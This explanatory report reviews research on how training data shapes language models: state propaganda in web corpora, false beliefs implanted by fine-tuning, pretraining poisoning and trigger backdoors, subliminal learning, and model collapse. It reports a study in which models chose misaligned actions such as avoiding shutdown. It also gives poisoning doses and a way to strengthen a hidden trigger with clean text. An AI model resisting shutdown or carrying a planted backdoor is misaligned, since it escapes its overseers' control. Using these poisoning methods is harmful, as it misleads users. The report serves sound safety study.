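DFRLab goes further and predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects important to Russian foreign policy. It cites an experiment, covered in the next section, in which 250 planted documents changed how models behaved. But the audit cannot show that any developer has trained on the Pravda pages. The pages would first have to pass the developer's filters, and at least one developer has removed the network's sites by name.

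### What a model could recite

DFRLab tested whether a model had learned propaganda from the web by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. The researchers used the base version, which has had no post-training, because a version trained as an assistant might refuse or paraphrase.

A model's long word-for-word continuation of a text is strong evidence that its training data contained the text. Suppose the model's best guess at the next token is right half the time on text it has never seen. If the guesses are independent, it would get 100 tokens in a row right about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

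| Material | In Common Crawl | Continuation by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 on US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian campaign Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No match |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their text | No match |
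| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War | Readable text | Almost word for word |

The Chinese results depended on how the websites were built. Glassbridge news pages use a program to load the article after the page opens. Common Crawl's software doesn't run such programs, so it archived only the empty frame of each page. It could read the press releases on the same firms' sites because they load as ordinary text. The documentary's press release also appeared on PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may have learned it from there.

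The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab concludes that the campaign has made little progress with language models, which may be right, since Meta's filters could have removed the site. But models can reproduce only a small part of their training text verbatim, mostly passages that occur many times. The archive held many copies of the RT article, and other sites reprint RT's stories. The Doppelgänger pages may have been thousands of different texts that each appeared only once in the training data. In that case, the model could have picked up their slant without being able to reproduce any of them.

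Reciting an article is also different from repeating its claims in an answer. The model might have recited a fact-check too if given its first line. DFRLab does not report asking the model whether the United States ran biological laboratories in Ukraine.

The test could not cover Pravda because Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, before the network had published most of its text and almost a year before Common Crawl began archiving the network's English site in quantity. The audit shows that Pravda pages are available to developers and that one model had memorised other state propaganda, but it provides no evidence that a model has learned from Pravda.

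### Chinese state media in a training corpus

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed propaganda from a corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. Five of their six linked studies concern China, where the government writes some news articles centrally and directs newspapers to print them. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to these government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected.

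They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus that other researchers had built by cleaning and deduplicating text from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their shared five-word sequences and set the threshold for a match at a similarity of 0.2. For example, two documents that each have 500 different sequences and share 100 of them have a similarity of 100/500, or 0.2. Two assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

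About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword, among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, but was close to the overall rate among those that mention football or the weather. The researchers also searched the corpus for text from a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles and found about a twelfth as many matches.

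Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who blocked official outlets would have missed most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most of the matching documents shared only passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, often because official phrases had spread across the Chinese web. The 1.64% therefore measures how widely the state's wording appears, and many of the pages that contain it are not propaganda articles.

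Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of that media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and checked how closely its continuation matched the second half. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

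These percentages do not apply to state media as a whole, because the researchers chose phrases that recur often and so are easy to memorise. They cite an estimate that one older model could recite only about 1% of its training text. Many of the phrases were political slogans, which a model might complete because they are predictable, but the researchers found that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which are harder to explain as predictable slogans.

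### What extra training did to a model's answers

A memorised phrase shows that a model has seen a text, but not that the text has changed its answers. To test for a change, Waight and colleagues further pretrained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy received scripted news. Another received unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. A third received ordinary Chinese web text, excluding documents that matched state media.

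After the same English-language post-training, each copy answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a copy that had received no extra pretraining, and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the answer from the copy that received it about 50% of the time. After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, it picked that copy's answer almost 80% of the time.

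The copies' answers to one question, whether China is an autocracy, show how large the change could be.

| Extra pretraining | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | China is an autocracy, with power concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 ordinary web documents | China is an autocracy led by the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | China is not an autocracy but has a hybrid system |
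| 64,000 scripted news articles | China is not an autocracy but a democracy |

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable overall, so learning from any Chinese web text accounts for part of the effect. Scripted news had the largest effect. The unscripted articles covered the same subjects in the same years, so the extra effect probably comes from how the scripted ones presented those subjects. The change also carried over to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and to questions in traditional Chinese characters, which share many tokens with the simplified characters used on the mainland. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

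The figure of 6,400 is not the number of articles needed to sway a commercial model. The researchers trained the model on these articles at the very end of its pretraining, when text tends to have more influence than it does earlier. The articles were also the only text in that round, whereas matching documents make up 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. To save computing power, the researchers adjusted only a small set of numbers added to the model, instead of the whole model.

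The slant became weaker when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. They used about 6,700 examples, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, so the slant might fade further in a finished product.

### The same question in two languages

A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question. If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers should therefore be more favourable to China when the question is in Chinese than when it is in English.

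Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which language each answer was originally in. On questions about China, the assistants rated the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

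The researchers then used language models as judges, which let them test more chatbots. The figures for China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, so each company's larger model showed the larger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear preference on the United States or Britain.

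The researchers also tested questions from real users, taking 822 messages that people had written to ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. But the researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the ChatGPT collection began with Chinese politics.

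In a sample of 98 of those political conversations, 47% of users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or work document, while 30% wanted information or an opinion. If users publish some of those documents, the slant returns to the web under a human author's name.

The last of the six studies extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to the models, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable to its government than the English one. Where the press was freest, the language made little difference or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China,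 so the models were not simply more positive in certain languages.

The main results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the phrase test and both language comparisons with models current in spring 2026. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about their research, reports the same relationship between press freedom and slant for GPT-5.5, this time in 38 countries.

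### How strong the case is

Waight and colleagues warn, "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own." People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, and a developer's post-training may work differently in each language. Countries without a free press also differ from others in many ways besides their media. The researchers argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together.

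The main gap in the evidence is that the researchers could not change the training data of commercial models. They could do this only with small open models, and could only observe the answers of commercial ones. The conclusion that state media caused the slant in commercial chatbots is therefore an inference, although a well-supported one.

Censorship makes the cause harder to isolate. The Chinese government removes critical text from the web as well as adding favourable text, so even a corpus of ordinary Chinese pages is missing much of the criticism. This may partly explain why the ordinary web text also made Llama 2 more favourable to the government. Deleting every state article from a corpus would not restore the text that censors had removed.

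The slant in American models is also mild compared with that in a Chinese one. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which comes from a Chinese developer, the same questions in the same language, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China 99% of the time.

Research on Western politics also links a model's opinions to its corpus. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the open training data of three families of models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the data correlated strongly with the positions the models took (0.88), and most of the models showed this correlation before any post-training. But the pretraining corpora leaned in very similar directions, so each model's positions would probably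 have matched another model's corpus about as well as its own. The result supports the idea that models learn slant from text, but the study did not trace that slant to particular documents.

### State media from 136 countries

In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues released a much broader collection of state media, described in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. It contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million without repeats from different crawls. All of them come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two corpora that their makers had already filtered, so state media survive at least some of the filters that developers use.

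The researchers define state media broadly enough to include the BBC, and use an outside database to separate independent outlets from government-controlled ones. Among English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Some of the labels are debatable. The database counts Al Jazeera as controlled, and in 2025 it began counting Voice of America's parent agency as controlled too. Under the database's 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

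The sharp rise in the controlled share since 2024 came mainly from a loss of independent journalism. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the controlled shares shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of that fall to publishers who now block crawlers. Many of these publishers object to AI companies using their work without payment, but blocking crawlers also leaves government outlets with a larger share of the remaining news.

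The English collection includes 8.3 million pages from Russian state media, about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages in DFRLab's audit. The counts use different methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that openly Russian outlets have been a much bigger source of slanted English text than the Pravda network.

State media supply a far higher share of pages in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). In Uyghur and Belarusian, controlled outlets account for almost three-fifths of the state media pages. A high share doesn't always mean propaganda, since independent public broadcasters supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian.

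The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, probably mainly because Li and colleagues identified state media by web address, which misses state wording on other sites. If only 12% of the 1.64% came from official or news sites, that part would also be about 0.2%. The studies used different corpora and lists of sites, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the new dataset also understates the spread of state wording in other countries where governments control the press.

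Li and colleagues gave the articles to four models as search results for questions about disputed territories, without training any model on them. In half of the 16 set-ups, the articles made the models' answers agree less often with Wikipedia on who controls a territory. The articles rarely increased agreement. Because this study tested live search, the Llama experiments remain the best direct evidence on training.

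### Whether AI-written propaganda would do the same

People wrote most of the text in these studies, and most of them were not trying to influence AI. Newspapers printed the scripted Chinese articles between 2012 and 2022, almost all of them before ChatGPT was released. Even the Pravda network mostly uses software to translate and repost what people have written. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Their results show that models learn from slanted text, but not that AI-generated text has already slanted a model.

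AI-written propaganda in a corpus probably has no less effect than human-written propaganda, because training treats a sentence the same way whoever wrote it. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when a source produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that has little other text and is mostly spoken in one country. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of text. Consistent wording is harder to maintain, because a publisher who has a chatbot reword every article so that none are removed as duplicates loses the repetition that helps a model memorise phrases. Every version could still make the same claim.

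AI-written propaganda could probably have the most influence in small languages. The dataset from Li and colleagues covers only languages with more than 100,000 pages. In a language near that limit, 10,000 new articles would equal about a tenth of the existing pages. Writing them with OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model would cost about $6, or perhaps a few times more, since rarer languages often need more tokens per word. The articles would still have to be crawled and pass the filters, and a cheap model may write badly in such languages. But Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official whom Baker and Bengani interviewed, fears that AI companies may have too few specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of their training data.

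## How much false text it takes to change what a model asserts

The amount of false text needed to change a model's answers depends largely on what else the model has learned about the subject, and on what counts as a change. Ten thousand false articles might change its answers about an obscure subject but not about a familiar one.

### When a model believes a claim

A chatbot that repeats a falsehood may only be following the premise of the question. To count as believing a claim, a model must assert it, reason from it and maintain it when challenged. "Believing" here describes behaviour and does not imply an inner life. A model that believed freezing could repair a crashed helmet would advise people to try it, leave replacement helmets out of a cycling club's budget, and stand by its advice if a user objected that crushed foam stays crushed.

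Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply training can implant false claims in a language model. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They then fine-tuned (briefly trained further) Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B on those documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

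One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model reasoned from this claim, the researchers had it write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run.

Most of the false claims passed these tests. The models also defended them through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Telling a model that its recent training had been false, and that it should rely on common sense, lowered its belief only slightly. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one example, a model still had the accurate information, noting that 350°F was common advice, but settled on 450°F.

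The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. The researchers also used a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to try to separate true statements from false ones. The strictest version of this test used a smaller Llama model.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Could the probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held up | No |
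| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up | In two cases out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often failed | Yes |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. It therefore only partly met the stricter standard for believing the claim.

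The best predictor of whether the extra training succeeded was the probability the model had assigned to the false answer beforehand. Models therefore learn propaganda about an invented but ordinary event much more easily than a claim that contradicts physics. Live search is also most vulnerable to invented stories about ordinary events.

### Reading a claim and believing it

A model can act on a false claim in its prompt without believing it. When Slocum and colleagues put false claims in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the model often used the claims but abandoned them when challenged. Putting claims in the prompt is more like live search than training.

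In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to remove that difference. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt, so that safety researchers could test how a model behaves in situations they can't stage. They counted an answer as belief only if it acted on the claim without naming the prompt as the source. The original model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard in 9% of its answers to simple questions. When it went along with a claim, it almost always cited the prompt.

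The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the false fact it was about. On facts that had not appeared in training, the belief rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned a general habit of accepting what the marked text stated. But it backed down under repeated objections more often than models trained separately on each fact.

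Sutradhar and Roger also added a round of training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate again but made it harder to interpret, because the model was now being trained for the test. The separately trained models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a nonexistent river. Learning a single falsehood thoroughly can therefore damage unrelated knowledge.

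### About a million tokens

Slocum and colleagues repeated their training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens, and more documents helped with the least plausible claims. The 6,400 scripted articles that made Llama 2 more favourable to China fall within this range.

Changing what a model asserts through ordinary web text would probably take larger amounts than these. As in the Llama 2 experiment, the documents came late in training, and here they made up half of the text in that round of training. They also all supported the same detailed story, whereas web pages on a disputed subject contradict one another.

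Experiments that plant text during pretraining are more realistic. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. In one experiment, the planted text gave false answers to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile is longer than the Yangtze, and favoured one brand in each of 50 product comparisons. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers more than models trained without that text, including on reworded questions that were not in their training data.

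The 0.1% share amounted to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the 100 comparisons if the researchers divided it evenly. The planted text was also much closer in form to the test questions than a propaganda article would be. The test compared the probabilities of two ready-made answers, so it showed which one a model favored but didn't test whether the model would reason from the claim or defend it.

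Zhang and colleagues also used a much smaller share, 0.001%, to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They did not test whether so little text could change what a model asserts.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. That could be a relative increase, which would raise a rate of 7% to 7.3%, or an increase in percentage points, which would raise it to 11.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this share, and that the damage in these experiments spread to medical subjects the planted text had not covered.

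*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, reports that the harmful answers were responses to adversarial prompts, so they don't show how often an ordinary patient would receive one. The review also notes that the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the problem.

All three studies found an effect with roughly a million tokens per claim or subject, or about 900 articles of the length a content farm might publish. That figure is not a threshold, because the studies measured different things and a smaller dose of false text might also have worked in Zhang's experiment.

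### What 250 documents did

The best-known result on planted text involves a far smaller amount. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters each. Planting 100 documents was not enough to change the models' behaviour, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

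DFRLab cited this result in its prediction about the Pravda pages, but training on the 250 documents made the models produce gibberish, not assert a false claim. The gibberish appeared only after a trigger, an unusual string of characters that the researchers had chosen. Researchers call this hidden response a backdoor.

The trigger also does not appear on ordinary web pages, so only the planted documents taught the models what should follow it. A false claim about Ukraine, however, competes with news reports, encyclopedia articles and fact-checks on the same subject.

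Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the planted examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The result depended mostly on the number of planted examples and changed little when the ordinary examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, so the finding is not limited to gibberish. But they did not try to plant a false belief, and they say more complex behaviours may need more data.

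### When the number matters and when the share does

A simplified calculation shows why a trigger and a false claim behave differently. Suppose that n₁ passages in a corpus give a false answer to a question and n₂ give the accurate one, and that nothing in the surrounding text tells the two groups apart. If p is the probability that the model gives the false answer, the quantity that training minimises for these passages is

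−n₁ log p − n₂ log(1 − p)

which is smallest when

p = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

With 250 false passages and 10,000 accurate ones, the false share p is 2.4%. If the corpus doubles and both groups double with it, p stays at 2.4%. What a model asserts about a disputed claim therefore depends on the false share of the text on that question.

For a trigger, n₂ is zero, so p is 1 however large the corpus is. Training only has to include the trigger often enough for the model to learn the response, which is why the number of documents matters. An obscure claim is closer to this case. If only 50 accurate passages oppose the 250 false ones, p is 83%.

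The planted text's share of the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide in both cases.

The difference between disputed claims and triggers also explains why two of the studies appear to conflict. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, according to TechSpot. Both the corpus and the number of articles are 20 times as large as in their own experiment. Souly and colleagues, however, found that the number needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. Both can be right, because a larger corpus normally contains more accurate text about vaccines but still contains no ordinary text about the trigger.

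The formula also suggests that a chatbot's answers could change suddenly. If a chatbot always gave its most probable answer, it would never state a falsehood that had a 40% share of the relevant text, and would always state one with a 60% share. If it instead chose answers in proportion to their probability, it would state the falsehood gradually more often as that share grew.

Real models respond to more than the number of passages. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models asserted whichever conflicting claim appeared most often, as the formula predicts, and other work in which models favoured claims from sources that looked trustworthy. In their own experiment, it made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. This suggests that a model may not automatically discount an unknown website.

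The order in which a model trains on documents also matters. Llama had presumably learned from many recipes for cakes baked at 350°F, yet 40,000 later documents outweighed them. The formula weights all passages equally regardless of order, so it would have overestimated the recipes' influence.

The datasets in the pretraining experiments probably also contained accurate text on the same subjects as the false text. Zhang and colleagues planted their comparisons in a sample of ordinary training data, and PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes the dataset that Alber and colleagues altered as popular. But these results don't show how much accurate text it takes to protect a model. A direct test would keep the false articles fixed, vary the number of accurate ones on the same claim, and train a new model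 from scratch each time.

### Text about how AI behaves

Training text can affect how a model behaves as well as what it asserts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on stories about badly behaved AI systems makes it behave badly. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the training text, in which an AI system faced a difficult choice.

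They then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and offered it two actions for each. One action followed its developers' intentions, and the other, which the researchers call misaligned, went against those intentions, for example by avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the table's first group of questions, but not those in the second.

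| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The harmful stories had a small effect that did not carry over to new situations. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the six-point rise could be chance variation between training runs. The favourable stories had a much larger effect, which did carry over. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones.

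The second row suggests that ordinary web discussion of AI makes models behave somewhat worse. However, the two models differed in more than their exposure to that discussion, because the filter removed more than 9% of the pretraining data and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.

All of this evidence comes from choices between two written options, which measure a tendency and not what a model would do with real tools. The dose was also much larger than in the experiments on beliefs. One percent of the pretraining text was 5 billion tokens, thousands of times as many as Alber and colleagues used for vaccines. But timing mattered here too. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of favourable stories at the very end, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the stories had run throughout training.

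### Traits that the text does not state

A model can even pick up a trait from text that never mentions it. In the main example in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The researchers passed on broadly harmful behaviour in the same way, through data that looked harmless.

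*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) later confirmed the basic finding for animal preferences in an open model, with some differences in the size of the effect. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended it to a skill. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers to unrelated questions improved its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

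A fact-checker could not catch this kind of influence, because the text contains no claim to check. But it works only when teacher and student start from the same base model. A new model normally starts pretraining from random numbers, so it does not share a starting point with the chatbots whose text is on the web. The effect is therefore more of a concern when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another model with the same base than when a new model is pretrained on chatbot articles from the web.

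Researchers don't yet agree on how general the effect is. Nature Asia reports that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits tested, such as favourite animals, were simple. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adjusts only a small set of added numbers.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did find the effect when they adjusted the whole model, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

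### When clean text strengthens the effect

The main experiment from Clarke and colleagues shows that adding clean text does not always dilute planted text. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

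The explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast. With only the first set, a student can't tell whether the trait belongs to the task of writing numbers or to the name, and training favours the task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, in which the strength of the learned trait is

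L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)]

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples match the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 planted examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. With the same clean examples but only 100 planted ones, the strength is 6%, so a minimum number of planted examples is still necessary, which was about 500 in the experiment.

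The effect does not require related models. In another experiment, the planted examples were 600 requests answered with outdated bird names. At most 10% of the resulting models' answers to Michael sounded like someone from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, this rose to more than 70%.

These results come from fine-tuning small models, and no one has shown the same effect in pretraining. Unrelated clean text usually weakened the effect or did nothing, so a large and varied web corpus might not provide the necessary contrast. But a language could conceivably have the same effect as the name Michael. If slanted articles on a subject are mostly in one language and balanced articles mostly in another, a model might learn to confine the slant to the first language. That would fit the differences between chatbots' answers in Chinese and English,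 though Clarke and colleagues did not test this possibility.

If a developer trains a test model on a suspicious batch of text and sees no change, the batch may still be harmful, because its effect may depend on the rest of the training data.

### Whether post-training can undo it

Post-training removes some of what a model learned from planted text, but not reliably. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary safety training removed a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but the false comparisons and the gibberish response remained. But their post-training was modest by commercial standards, and their models had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset.

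Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations. When the models were also instructed to be helpful and harmless, the one trained on unaltered web text made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on favourable stories. The difference produced by pretraining had narrowed but was still large.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on stories of misaligned AI behaved better than the model trained on unaltered web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, removing every harmful document from a corpus could sometimes make the finished model worse. But when they added the harmful stories only near the end of training, some of the damage lasted.

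Other studies don't settle whether such changes survive later training. Souly and colleagues did not test their backdoors against realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. Slocum and colleagues showed that a belief can withstand argument, but they added their false claims after post-training, so their results don't show whether it can withstand correction through further training.

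Post-training probably works best on the problems that its examples cover. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, the safety examples mostly concerned users' harmful requests, and the model trained on favourable stories became slightly more likely to make misaligned choices. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the examples and those choices. A false claim about an obscure subject is even less likely to appear in the examples. A few conversations about crushed foam might correct the freezer claim, but someone at the company would first have to discover that the model asserts it.

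## How training on model output causes model collapse

Model collapse needs no planted text, only a loop in which each model learns from what an earlier one wrote.

The first studies of model collapse mostly used the simplest version of this loop. Researchers train a model on real data and have it generate a new dataset. They train a second model on that dataset alone, use it to generate the next dataset, and so on, adding no real data after the first round.

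*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, preprint 2023, published in *Nature* in July 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tail of the original distribution, which consists of rare items such as uncommon facts, words or views. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

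Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error that build up from one generation to the next. The main one is statistical approximation error, which arises because a finite sample never represents the full data perfectly. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't match the shape of the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks will have its peak between them, where there may be no data. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Greater flexibility can help or hurt, because a more flexible model captures the true pattern better but also copies more of the random noise in its sample.

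Statistical error alone is enough to cause collapse, as two short calculations show.

### How a rare item disappears

Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 medical case notes, and a model writes new notes in which each disease is exactly as common as in its training data. One real case in 1,000 is a particular rare disease. The probability that a sample of 1,000 notes doesn't include it is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

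A model trained on such a sample assigns the disease a probability of zero. It will never write a note about the disease, so no later model in the loop can learn about it, even though every note in the corpus may be true.

If the disease survives the first sample, it can still vanish in any later round. The number of notes that mention it varies by chance around the previous round's number, and once it reaches zero it stays there. The chance that the disease has vanished is 53% after two rounds, 73% after five, 84% after ten and 98% after a hundred.

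The average number of notes about the disease remains one throughout. In the 16% of cases where the disease is still present after ten rounds, about six notes mention it on average. This stable average can hide the loss of individual diseases. If a corpus of 100,000 notes had one note on each of 1,000 rare diseases, only about 160 of those diseases would be left after ten rounds of copying, but rare diseases as a group would still make up about 1% of the notes.

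More common items last much longer. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that an item which appears c times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−c/k)

An item that appears 1,000 times is therefore almost certain to survive ten rounds, while an item that appears once is guaranteed only about a 10% chance. The time it takes to forget an item grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared at the start. These results closely predicted how much vocabulary survived in tests on simple models that predict each word from the few before it. The models generated a million tokens of Wikipedia-style text per round.

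The rule that a lost item can't return holds strictly only for a model that copies frequencies exactly. A neural network assigns some probability to text it has never seen, so it could produce a lost word again by chance. It is much less likely to recover a specific fact, such as the symptoms of the missing disease.

### How variety shrinks

The second calculation concerns a quantity that varies around an average, such as restaurant review scores. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread. In each round, a model fits a bell curve to the scores of n reviews, then writes n new reviews with scores drawn from that curve.

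The standard way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their own mean, x̄:

s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This estimate is too low on average, because the sample mean always lies at least as close to the sample as the true mean does. The exact relationship is

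Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages nσ². The last term averages σ², because the mean of n scores has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term, so the expected value of s² is (1 − 1/n)σ². Each round removes the same fraction again, and after k rounds the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵏ σ²

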